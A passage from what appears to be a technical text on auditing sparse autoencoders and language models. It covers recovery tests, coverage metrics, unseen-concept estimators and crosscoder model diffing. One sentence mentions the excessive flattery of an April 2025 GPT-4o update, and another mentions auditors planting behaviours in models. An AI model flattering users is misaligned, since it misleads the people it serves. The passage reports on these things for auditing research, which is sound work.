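The search starts with the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. A rare concept has little effect on the average error but may show up in the errors at individual positions. In the earlier illustration, the missing concept carries 20 percent of the average variance wherever it is present. If the typical error is 9 percent, the error at those positions rises to about 29 percent. Any dominant direction should be removed from the activations first, and errors are best compared among inputs of the same kind, since some kinds are harder to reconstruct in general. A small SAE is enough for this step because larger ones fail in mostly the same places.

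A large error alone doesn't identify a concept. If 1 position in 50 has an error of 29 percent for other reasons, those positions will outnumber the ones with the concept by 200 to 1. The researcher therefore clusters the error vectors by direction. Positions missing the same feature should have errors that point in a similar direction, while unrelated errors should scatter. The researcher then reads the inputs in each cluster and looks for what they share.

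Each promising cluster suggests a kind of data for training another dictionary. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) kept an existing SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B fixed and trained a second one to predict its error on data from a chosen subject. They then added the two SAEs' outputs. The second SAE had only 1,024 features, with about five active at a time.

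| Text | Variance explained by the first SAE | With the second SAE added |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

Adding the second SAE changed the results on general text by less than 1 percent. But training on the error isn't essential. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 random new features to the original SAE and trained only those, they also reached 77.4 percent on the UN debates, with slightly more active features. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates raised the figure to 85.0 percent but lowered the variance explained on general text from 71.9 to 51.5 percent. A new dictionary trained only on the specialized data, like the medical ones, is a reasonable choice if there is no need to keep the old features.

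These gains don't show how many new concepts the second SAE found. Some of the improvement on Russian could come from a single direction common to all Russian text. Subtracting the average error on Russian text before training would remove that effect. A researcher can also train another SAE of the same size on the errors from randomly chosen inputs, as a control. Any features it shares with the second SAE are probably general corrections to the first.

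The features that appear only for the chosen cluster are new candidates. Most will have no label, so they need the same tests as any other unmatched feature. They should also reduce the error on new inputs from a different source, because a second dictionary can learn the quirks of one dataset as easily as a concept. This procedure won't find absorbed concepts or curved ones that the SAE has split into pieces, since the SAE can reconstruct both well. Finding those requires searching the features that already fire.

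## Measuring coverage with concepts whose answers are withheld

A researcher who has searched the features, the reconstruction error and the dead features still doesn't know how much the search missed, because nobody can list the unnamed concepts it failed to find. But the researcher can run a recovery test on concepts that do have names. The researcher withholds their labels, runs the search as usual, and then uses the labels to count how many of the concepts it found. The share recovered is an estimate of the search's coverage of those concepts.

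Simon and Zou's count of 143 out of 433 Swiss-Prot concepts came from something close to a recovery test, except that they used the labels to choose their SAEs.

### Coverage at a threshold

Beattie and colleagues ran two recovery tests before ranking features for butterflies. In the first, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on DINOv3's activations for general photographs. They then used ADE20K, a different set of photographs whose labels divide each scene into 151 classes such as person, toilet and chandelier. For each class, they found the single feature that best predicts which patches belong to it and scored that feature by its average precision (AP).

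To calculate AP, sort all the patches from the highest feature value to the lowest. Each time the list reaches a patch of the class, note the precision so far, and then average these numbers. If a class has three patches, in places 1, 3 and 6, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the AP is 0.72. Coverage at a threshold $t$ is the share of classes whose best feature reaches an AP of at least $t$:

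$$\text{Coverage}(t) = \frac{\text{number of classes } c \text{ with } \max_i \text{AP}_{i,c} \ge t}{\text{number of classes}}$$

Beattie and colleagues set $t$ to 0.3, which is fairly lenient. A feature would pass if it fired on 30 percent of a class's patches and nowhere else, or if it fired on all of them but only 30 percent of the patches it fired on belonged to the class.

The 0.3 threshold is also easier to reach for common classes, because a feature of pure noise has an AP roughly equal to the class's share of all patches. The threshold is only 1.5 times that AP for a class that fills a fifth of the patches, but 300 times for a class that fills one patch in a thousand.

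### Results on photographs and fish

The table compares the SAEs with three older methods. K-means assigns each patch to one of 16,384 clusters, PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and SemiNMF builds activations from parts that it can add but not subtract. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 highest-scoring patches that have the same label.

| Method | Active features per patch | Variance unexplained | Purity | Coverage at 0.3 |
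|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 50.8% | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 256 | 28.8% | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 29.8% | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Plain SAE | 379 | 16.6% | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 59.1% | 0.808 | 0.405 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 64 | 20.7% | 0.788 | 0.576 |

The best SAE covered about 87 of the 151 classes, compared with about 12 for PCA and 4 for k-means. K-means had as many clusters as the SAEs had features, so the number of candidates doesn't explain the difference.

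The clusters were purer than the plain SAE's features. They probably scored badly on coverage because 16,384 clusters split each class into pieces too small to reach an AP of 0.3. Coverage at a threshold therefore counts a concept as missed if the dictionary has divided it among many features, even if each feature is accurate.

The Matryoshka SAE without TopK left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, over three times as much as the plain SAE, but it covered about 50 percent more classes. Measuring reconstruction is therefore not a substitute for a recovery test. The comparison doesn't show which property of the Matryoshka SAE helped, because that SAE also used far fewer features per patch.

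For the second test, Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and looked for ten body parts. Experts had outlined these parts in 4,600 other photographs, a dataset called FishVista. Coverage was 0.7, or seven of the ten parts. Parts that fill fewer patches had lower AP. This is partly arithmetic, because the AP of a noise feature also falls as a part gets rarer, but the pattern agrees with the results on synthetic data below.

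These tests only partly withheld the labels. Beattie and colleagues trained many SAEs with different settings and used labels from ADE20K's training images to choose which one to report. They also used labels to match a feature to each class. Coverage of 0.576 therefore means the dictionary contains suitable features for 58 percent of the classes. A researcher without labels would still have to notice those features among 16,384, which is the step the butterfly ranking tested.

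The result also depends on the model and the layer. When Beattie and colleagues applied the best SAE method to another image model, Perception Encoder, coverage was only 0.092, although the SAE left just 12 percent of the variance unexplained. In DINOv3, Matryoshka SAEs covered 8 percent of the classes at layer 14 and 38 percent at layer 22. If no feature detects a class but a classifier trained with labels on the full activations does so easily, the SAE has missed it. If the classifier fails too, the model may not represent the class at that layer, so the class probably shouldn't count in the denominator.

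### Why raw satellite embeddings covered more than SAEs

A study of satellite data seems to contradict the results on photographs. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarizes a year of satellite observations as 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features, about 16 of them active per square, then checked 159 classes from published maps, such as crops, roads and soil types. They counted a class as covered if any feature separated it from other land with an AUROC of at least 0.60, even if the feature was lower where the class was present.

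| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| The 64 raw numbers | 151 | 147 |
| PCA | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 111 | 87 |
| SAE with a random, frozen decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Random dictionary, no training | 120 | 88 |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input.

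The 64 raw numbers covered 151 classes, more than any SAE. Much of the difference from the photograph study may come from the choice of score, because AUROC and AP rate vague features very differently. Suppose a class makes up 1 percent of the land. Feature A fires on 30 percent of the class and nowhere else. Feature B fires equally strongly on the entire class and on 70 percent of all other land. Both have an AUROC of 0.65, but A has an AP of about 0.31, while B's is 0.014, barely above the 0.01 expected by chance.

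Raw dimensions behave more like feature B. When Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 groups, the median raw dimension was associated with 12 of them, so one dimension can help cover many classes without isolating any. By contrast, 88 percent of the Matryoshka SAE's features were associated with at most one group, and most with none.

AUROC also gives sparse features low scores. A feature that never fires outside a class has an AUROC of $0.5 + p/2$, where $p$ is the share of the class on which it fires, so it must fire on at least a fifth of the class to reach 0.60. The average SAE feature here is active on only 1.6 percent of all land, so a class that the SAE has split among regional features can easily count as uncovered. AUROC is still useful to someone who wants to detect a class, and the raw dimensions were better for that purpose. In a comparison of the most specific match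 for each concept group, they averaged 0.84 and the SAE features averaged 0.75.

Researchers have to apply whichever score they choose in the same way to every method. If they credited each feature only with the class it matches best, the raw embedding could cover at most 64 classes, because it has 64 dimensions, while an SAE with 1,024 features could still cover all 159. Benson and colleagues point out that this would give the SAEs an advantage that disappears when any feature can count for several classes.

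Coverage also depends on the threshold. When it rises from 0.60 to 0.65, the BatchTopK SAE covers 24 fewer classes and the raw embedding only four fewer. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before they see the results, or report coverage at several thresholds.

### Synthetic activations with known answers

Labels on photographs and maps cover only what people chose to mark, but with synthetic data, researchers can know every concept. They invent a set of directions, add a few together at a time to make artificial activations, train an SAE on these activations, and check which directions it finds.

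In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation combined about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs settings that matched the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with any feature's decoder direction exceeded 0.8.

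In the simplest version, every direction was equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which gives each feature its own learned threshold for firing), explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200.

The second version was more realistic, with frequencies ranging from about 1 activation in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four SAE types now explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while the others recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. An SAE can thus explain most of the variance without finding most of the concepts.

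This test may be harder than it needs to be, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions interfere with each other. One measure of crowding is the average cosine between a direction and its closest neighbor, which is about 0.37 here by the formula in *SynthSAEBench*. It is about 0.15 in that paper's synthetic benchmark, which has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion concepts would crowd a model the size of Gemma 2 2B to roughly the same degree as its benchmark.

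The benchmark also imitates the way concepts depend on each other. About two thirds of its directions belong to trees, in which a concept can be present only if its parent is, just as a dog breed can be present only if a dog is. Sibling concepts can't be present together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, a quarter of the number of concepts, because real models probably contain more concepts than any SAE has features. At most a quarter of the concepts can therefore have their own feature.

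The best SAE, a Matryoshka type, had a mean F1 of only about 0.88 when each feature was used to detect the concept it matched best. Classifiers trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.974, so the information was present in the activations and the gap is a shortcoming of the SAEs. The 0.88 does not measure the share of concepts found, because it is an average over features and several features can match the same concept.

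As with the photographs, the SAEs that reconstructed best did not have the best features. A method called Matching Pursuit, which picks its active features one at a time, explained the most variance but matched the true directions poorly. When the researchers packed the directions closer together, its reconstruction improved but its match to the true directions got worse.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on this benchmark. TopK again came closest to the true directions and Matryoshka did worst, although Matryoshka did best in the benchmark's own experiments. The two studies trained the SAEs with different settings and scored them slightly differently. A recovery rate measured with one training setup may therefore not hold for other SAEs of the same type.

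### Random dictionaries as a baseline

In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match a known concept by luck. To find out how many, researchers can run the same test on a dictionary that has learned little or nothing. Korznikov and colleagues did this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with one part fixed at random values. In a variant, they let the decoder learn but required each of its directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

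The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma. Single-feature accuracy measures how well one feature classifies texts by a property such as language or topic; guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact and leaves others alone, for instance so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

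| Dictionary | Variance explained | Single-feature accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matches the trained SAEs on every measure. Their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs holds only if the best baseline is chosen separately for each measure. The dictionary that does best on editing is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of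 30 comparisons of single-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

The baselines are still a serious reason for caution about recovery tests. The SAE with a random decoder had 87 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing in single-feature accuracy. Its encoder was trained and could learn when each feature should fire, but even with a random encoder, the figure was 62 percent. In the satellite study, the SAE with a random decoder covered 129 classes and the comparable trained SAE covered 140, so learning the dictionary added 11 classes. Researchers should report the baseline's coverage next to their own, since readers who see only "140 of 159" are likely to think training achieved much more than it did.

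### How reliable the benchmarks are

The tests can also be noisy or measure the wrong thing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for language models. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and checked three of the tests against the true answers on synthetic data. That data came from *SynthSAEBench*, which he co-wrote, so this part of the audit shares that benchmark's assumptions.

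Two tests that delete the features most closely tied to a concept did badly. After the deletion, one checks whether classifiers for related concepts remain intact, and the other checks whether a biased classifier has lost its bias. With 500 features deleted, SAEs scored lower on both tests the longer they were trained. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on the bias test at its usual setting. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

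Tests of single-feature accuracy, which most resemble a recovery test, were more trustworthy. Their scores generally rose with the dictionary's true quality. With the standard five datasets, though, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The trained SAE and the one with a random decoder differed by 0.029 in the table above, so the test may be too noisy to separate them, even though Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. With 113 datasets, the smallest reliable difference was 0.004.

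SAEs with near-perfect scores can also differ greatly in how closely their features match the true concepts. When Chanin let a classifier use 16 features to detect one synthetic concept, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, but the average cosine between an SAE's features and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. If a search recovers nearly all the hidden concepts, the researcher should test it on harder concepts before comparing it with another search.

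Retraining added more noise. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and on many of the measures a different version scored best with each seed. A difference in coverage between two similar SAEs is therefore weak evidence that one is better unless it appears across several training runs.

### Putting an interval on a recovery rate

Suppose a researcher hides 30 concepts and the search finds 24, a recovery rate of 80 percent. Another 30 concepts of the same kind could easily have given a different rate. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 92 percent. If the true rate were 61 percent, the search would find 24 or more of the 30 only about 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 92 percent, finding 24 or fewer would be about as rare.

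A search that finds all 30 withheld concepts could still miss nearly one concept in ten. If it misses a share $m$ of concepts, it finds all 30 with probability $(1-m)^{30}$, which stays above 5 percent until $m$ reaches 9.5 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, the search would have to find 299 out of 299.

By the same method, finding seven of ten fish parts gives an interval of 35 to 93 percent, which is too wide to tell us much about coverage of fish anatomy in general. The best SAE's result on ADE20K gives 49 to 66 percent. Both intervals are calculated as if the hidden concepts were independent random draws from the concepts of interest. They don't include variation between training runs, and they are too narrow if the hidden concepts are closely related, as several kinds of forest are.

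Researchers who compare two searches on the same hidden concepts should publish which concepts each search found, because the totals alone don't show how easily luck could produce the difference. In the satellite study, the trained SAE covered 140 classes and the random baseline covered 129. If the trained SAE covered every class that the baseline covered and 11 more, luck would produce a split at least that lopsided about 0.1 percent of the time. If the trained SAE covered 20 classes that the baseline missed, and the baseline covered 9 that the trained SAE missed, luck would produce a split at least that lopsided about 6 percent of the time.

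### Named concepts, assumed directions and rarity

The most serious objection to recovery tests is that the hidden concepts are ones people have named. People tend to name what they can see, what they come across often and what they can easily tell apart. A dataset narrows the choice further, because each class needs enough examples to label. Unnamed concepts may be harder to find for the same reasons that nobody has named them. In that case, a search that recovers 80 percent of the named concepts will recover a smaller share of the unnamed ones, and the test can't show how much smaller.

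Synthetic concepts need no names, but both synthetic studies assume that each concept is a fixed direction and that an activation is a sum of a few directions. SAEs are based on the same theory, so these tests can't show what happens when it is wrong. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges this, and adds that nobody knows the right number of concepts or how strongly to correlate them. It presents the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when the theory holds is unlikely to work on a real model.

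Success on synthetic data is less informative. TopK SAEs recovered nearly every direction in the easiest synthetic test, but on Gemma they did not clearly outperform their own random baselines. Some auditors plant a behaviour in a real language model, which avoids inventing the activations, but someone still has to think of the behaviour.

Researchers can correct for a known difference in rarity between the hidden concepts and the unnamed ones. For example, if the 30 hidden concepts included 20 common ones, of which the search found 19, and 10 rare ones, of which it found 5, the overall rate would be 80 percent only because two thirds of the hidden concepts were common. If nine in ten unnamed concepts are rare, the expected rate for unnamed concepts is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 95, or about 55 percent.

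This correction assumes that an unnamed concept is as easy to find as a named one of the same frequency. It wouldn't help if unnamed concepts more often follow curved shapes, for example, or need several features at once. The researcher also has to guess what share of the unnamed concepts is rare, so reporting the rate for each frequency band is safer than reporting a single corrected figure.

Most of the hidden concepts should come from the rare band, where the recovery rate is least certain and matters most. Finding 5 of 10 hidden concepts gives an interval of 19 to 81 percent for the recovery rate, while finding 50 of 100 narrows it to 40 to 60 percent.

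## Estimating how many concepts remain unfound

A recovery test measures how many known concepts a search finds. Ecologists instead use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they haven't seen.

Estimating how many concepts remain unfound is like estimating how many species remain unseen, with inputs in place of trapped animals and features in place of species. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. The best-known answer, published by Good and Toulmin in 1956, alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on), which gives an estimate of 75. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky,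 Suresh and Wu, 2016) introduces the problem with this story.

### The next input and the total

The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is a different quantity from the number of species still unseen. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, describes the two as extreme cases of one problem. A return expedition catches a single specimen in the first case and never stops in the second.

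The chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species is fairly easy to estimate. The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once, called singletons, by the number of specimens. If any given specimen had been collected last, its species would have been new only if it was a singleton. The share of specimens that belong to singleton species therefore estimates the chance that the next one will be new.

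Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, proved that the expected chance that the next observation is a new species depends almost entirely on how many species appear once, twice, three times and so on. The influence of anything else about the population shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. A single estimate can still be far off. According to *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), a study of how much language models know beyond what they have been observed to produce, the Good-Turing estimator has very high variance.

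The total number is much harder to estimate. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answered a question about oil producers 15 times and gave six different answers. Three of them appeared once and two appeared twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new answer is therefore 3/15, or 0.20. In the population that the researchers constructed for this example, the true chance was 0.21, made up of 21 unseen answers with a probability of 0.01 each.

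The usual estimate of the number unseen is Chao's formula, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of species seen once and twice:

$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here it gives 9/4, or about two unseen answers instead of 21. That is too low by a factor of nine, even though the estimate of the chance was almost exact.

The statistician Anne Chao proposed the formula only as a lower bound. As Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage*, she argued that any number of undiscovered species could share the probability of finding something new. Suppose a protein model represents a million concepts that each occur in one protein in 10 billion. Together they would add only 0.0001 to the expected number of new concepts in the next protein. About two of them would appear in a sample of 20,000 proteins, and two more concepts seen only once would hardly change any estimate.

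### Inputs that carry many features

A butterfly belongs to one species, but many features fire on a single protein. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, studied this situation. If $K_1$ features appear in exactly one of $n$ inputs, their estimate is

$$\hat{M}_n = \frac{K_1}{n}$$

The formula is the same as before, but it gives the expected number of new features in the next input, which can be greater than 1. The researchers applied it to genetic variants in parts of the genome. After 20 genomes from Yoruba people, they expected 88 new variants in the next one, and after 40 they expected 27.

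No published study seems to have used these estimators on SAE features, so these counts are invented for illustration. Suppose researchers run a dictionary of 10,240 features on 20,000 proteins. Of these, 9,000 features fire at least once, including 300 that fire on exactly one protein and 150 that fire on exactly two. Each further protein should reveal about 300/20,000 = 0.015 new features, or one new feature per 67 proteins. The formula in Ayed and colleagues gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.008 to 0.045.

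This interval assumes that features occur independently of each other, which isn't true of real proteins. A single protein from an unusual family might account for 40 of the 300 singletons. Many of Eriksson's results don't need this assumption, but they do require independent inputs and a limit on how many species one input can contain. He gives the example of a cave that holds every animal. An expedition finds either all of them or none, and expeditions that find none give no information about how many there are. For a language model, the cave might be a language missing from the sample, because the first text in that language could make hundreds of new features fire.

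Proteins in a database aren't independent either, because many are close relatives. If every protein had an exact duplicate in the sample, no feature would fire on only one protein, and the estimate would be zero. Keeping one protein from each group of close relatives avoids this, but the estimate then applies only to a collection thinned in the same way.

The estimate also depends on what counts as firing. If 100 of the 300 singletons come from weak, accidental activity, the corrected rate falls from 0.015 to 0.010. Chao's formula is even more sensitive because it squares the number of singletons, so its estimate falls from 300 unseen features to 133.

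Researchers usually need more than one example to interpret a feature. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which measures how much of a machine-learning system's use lacks supporting data, extends the Good-Turing idea with a minimum number of examples. By a similar calculation, the expected number of features in the next protein that have at most one earlier example is $(K_1 + 2K_2)/n$, where $K_2$ is the number of features seen twice. This is 0.03, twice the rate for entirely new features.

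### What a fixed dictionary can't reveal

The estimate of 0.015 applies to features in the dictionary, not concepts in the model. Only 1,240 features have yet to fire, so more data can reveal at most that many. Chao's formula suggests that at least 300 of them are rare rather than dead, which is useful to know before discarding them. But a concept that the SAE leaves in its reconstruction error has no feature, so these counts can't include it.

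This estimate can be misleading when the dictionary is very small. If a dictionary has 100 features that each fire on thousands of proteins, there are no singletons, so the estimate of unfound concepts is zero even if the model represents thousands of others.

The same restriction applies in software testing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) has already applied these methods to fuzzers, programs that look for crashes by running other software on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. The estimates cover only what a particular fuzzer can reach from its starting files with its own ways of altering them, so code outside that range may contain any number of faults.

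### Lessons from software testing

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a library that reads image files, counting each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 seen only once and 70 seen twice. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. By Chao's formula, about 1,430 paths remained, so the fuzzer had found 78 percent of the total.

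After 24 hours, the same formula gave a share of 98 percent, which suggested that the search was nearly finished and implied a total of about 5,200 paths. But by the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the estimated total.

Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators of the total amount of code a fuzzer would find, and all of them predicted maximums that fuzzers later exceeded. They also examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. When they plotted progress against the logarithm of time, it showed signs of levelling off for only one program.

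Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, suggest that feedback may be responsible for the bias in estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. The formulas assume random sampling, but modern fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. The researchers plan to compare fuzzers with and without this feedback. A search for concepts could have a similar bias if researchers choose new proteins for their resemblance to ones on which interesting features fired.

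Researchers who check an estimate repeatedly and stop once it is low enough are likely to stop when it is low by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound that remains valid however often testers check it. When they tried it on records of about 5,000 coding-agent sessions, with failures grouped into 538 categories, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 percent.

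The bound doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are. Li and colleagues point out that if a failure can be too rare to detect and also cause unlimited harm, no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm. Similarly, a low rate of finding new concepts doesn't show that the remaining ones are unimportant.

### How far ahead the estimates reach

Corbet's question was about a return trip as long as the first. For a trip $t$ times as long, Good and Toulmin's formula becomes

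$$\hat{U} = t\Phi_1 - t^2\Phi_2 + t^3\Phi_3 - \cdots$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the number of species caught $i$ times. It works well when $t$ is at most 1. For a trip three times as long, the six species that Corbet caught 15 times contribute $3^{15} \times 6$, or about 86 million species, which makes the result useless.

Giving less weight to the later terms helps, but only to a limited extent. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that such estimators can predict the number of new species in a further sample up to some multiple of the original sample's size, and that this multiple grows with the logarithm of that size. They also proved that no estimator can do fundamentally better without assumptions about the population. Increasing the sample from 20,000 to 20 million proteins raises the natural logarithm from 9.9 to 16.8, so a thousand times more data raises the multiple by only about 70 percent.

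Eriksson (2026) shows that, for samples up to twice the original size, Good and Toulmin's formula is the only one that respects the problem's symmetries and has a useful error guarantee. He also derives prediction intervals for the formula on ordinary species data. For larger samples, up to the logarithmic limit, he gives a new estimator with much better worst-case guarantees.

Predictions beyond that limit require an assumption about rare species. Eriksson assumes that their frequencies follow a power law, which implies an endless supply of ever rarer species. If researchers have found $S$ species and a share $\alpha$ of them are singletons, then $r$ times as much additional data should reveal

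$$S\left((1+r)^{\alpha}-1\right)$$

new ones. In the protein illustration, $S$ is 9,000 and $\alpha$ is 300/9,000, so 100 times as many additional proteins should reveal about 1,500 new features. But only 1,240 are left. A power law can't hold indefinitely for a fixed dictionary, and whether it holds for the concepts in a model is unknown.

### Comparing two dictionaries

Researchers can use a second dictionary to estimate how many concepts the first one lacks. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. An ecologist catches some animals, marks them, releases them and later makes a second catch. If the second catch includes half of the marked animals, it probably contains about half of the whole population.

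Suppose, again for illustration, that researchers train dictionaries A and B independently on the same model. A has 4,000 features, B has 5,000, and 2,000 are in both. B contains half of A's features, so its 5,000 features should be about half of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{4{,}000 \times 5{,}000}{2{,}000} = 10{,}000$$

Together the dictionaries have 7,000 different features, which would leave 3,000 concepts unfound. This calculation assumes that every feature represents exactly one real concept, and that finding a concept in A makes it no more likely to appear in B. The table shows the true total for particular ways one of these assumptions could fail.

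| What is actually the case | True total | Error in the estimate of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Another 10,000 concepts are too rare for either dictionary | 20,000 | Too low |
| Each dictionary has 1,000 artefacts that the other lacks | 6,000 | Too high |
| Both dictionaries also contain 500 other concepts, but each splits them into two features that don't match the other's | 6,300 | Too high |

Both dictionaries are likely to miss some of the same concepts because they learn from similar data by similar methods. In a synthetic test in the 2025 position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, almost all of a dictionary's features went to the most common groups of data points and very few to the rare ones, an imbalance that another random seed wouldn't change.

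The estimate is too low even if the rare concepts are merely harder to find. Suppose a model has 10,000 concepts, and each of two dictionaries finds 80 percent of the easier half and 10 percent of the harder half. Each dictionary has 4,500 features, and they share 3,250, so the estimate is about 6,200 concepts. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that some features are harder to find than others. Six statistics from a single training run predicted which features would recur with other seeds, with an AUROC of 0.869.

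Artefacts and split concepts instead raise the estimate, because they add features without adding matches. The size of the increase depends on the rule for deciding when two features are the same. For two dictionaries of equal size, the estimated total is the size of one dictionary divided by the share of its features that also appear in the other. Ghosh and colleagues found an overlap of 67 percent with looser matching and 2 percent with stricter matching, which would put the total at about 1.5 times or 50 times the dictionary's size.

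The estimate also depends on training settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, about 64 percent of features were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56 percent when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Using these figures as overlaps gives estimates of about 1.6 times the dictionary's size, 1.8 times its size, and a number too large to be meaningful. The number of concepts in a model doesn't depend on how researchers train an SAE, so at least two of these estimates must be wrong.

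Chao's formula is just as sensitive to splitting. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped pieces of language-model output by the words they shared. With a strict rule for similarity, nearly every piece counted as its own species and the total appeared unbounded. A looser rule on the same data gave totals from about 191 to 550, depending on the task.

These errors can partly cancel out, so an estimate of 10,000 isn't a reliable upper or lower bound. Using two different kinds of search instead of two seeds should reduce the tendency to miss the same concepts, but it also makes the features harder to match.

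Researchers can use withheld concepts to check how serious the shared blind spots are. Suppose two dictionaries each find 50 of 100 withheld concepts. If their successes were independent, both would find about 25 of the same concepts. If they instead have 45 in common, capture-recapture estimates a total of 50 × 50/45, or about 56 concepts, well below the actual 100.

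## Comparing two language models to find concepts only one has

Auditors can't list every concept in a model, and estimates of how many their lists miss are unreliable. But for many audits, they only need to know which concepts a new model represents that an earlier or rival model doesn't. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines changed between two versions of a program. It doesn't require a list of suspected behaviours. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that it might have exposed the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release.

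### One dictionary with two decoders

Training a separate SAE on each model and comparing the dictionaries would work badly, because even two SAEs trained on the same model share only some of their features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a single dictionary for both models. Researchers run the same text through models A and B, which gives two activations for each token. An encoder combines them into one set of feature values, and each model has its own decoder:

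$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(\mathbf{E}^A\mathbf{x}^A + \mathbf{E}^B\mathbf{x}^B + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^A = \mathbf{D}^A\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}^A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = \mathbf{D}^B\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}^B$$

Feature $i$ has the same value $h_i$ for both models but two decoder vectors, $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$. If the feature helps to rebuild only model A's activations, training should shrink $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ toward zero. The relative length of the two vectors is therefore the sign that a feature belongs to one model. If $\ell_i^A$ and $\ell_i^B$ are their lengths, the ratio is

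$$R_i = \frac{\ell_i^A}{\ell_i^A + \ell_i^B}$$

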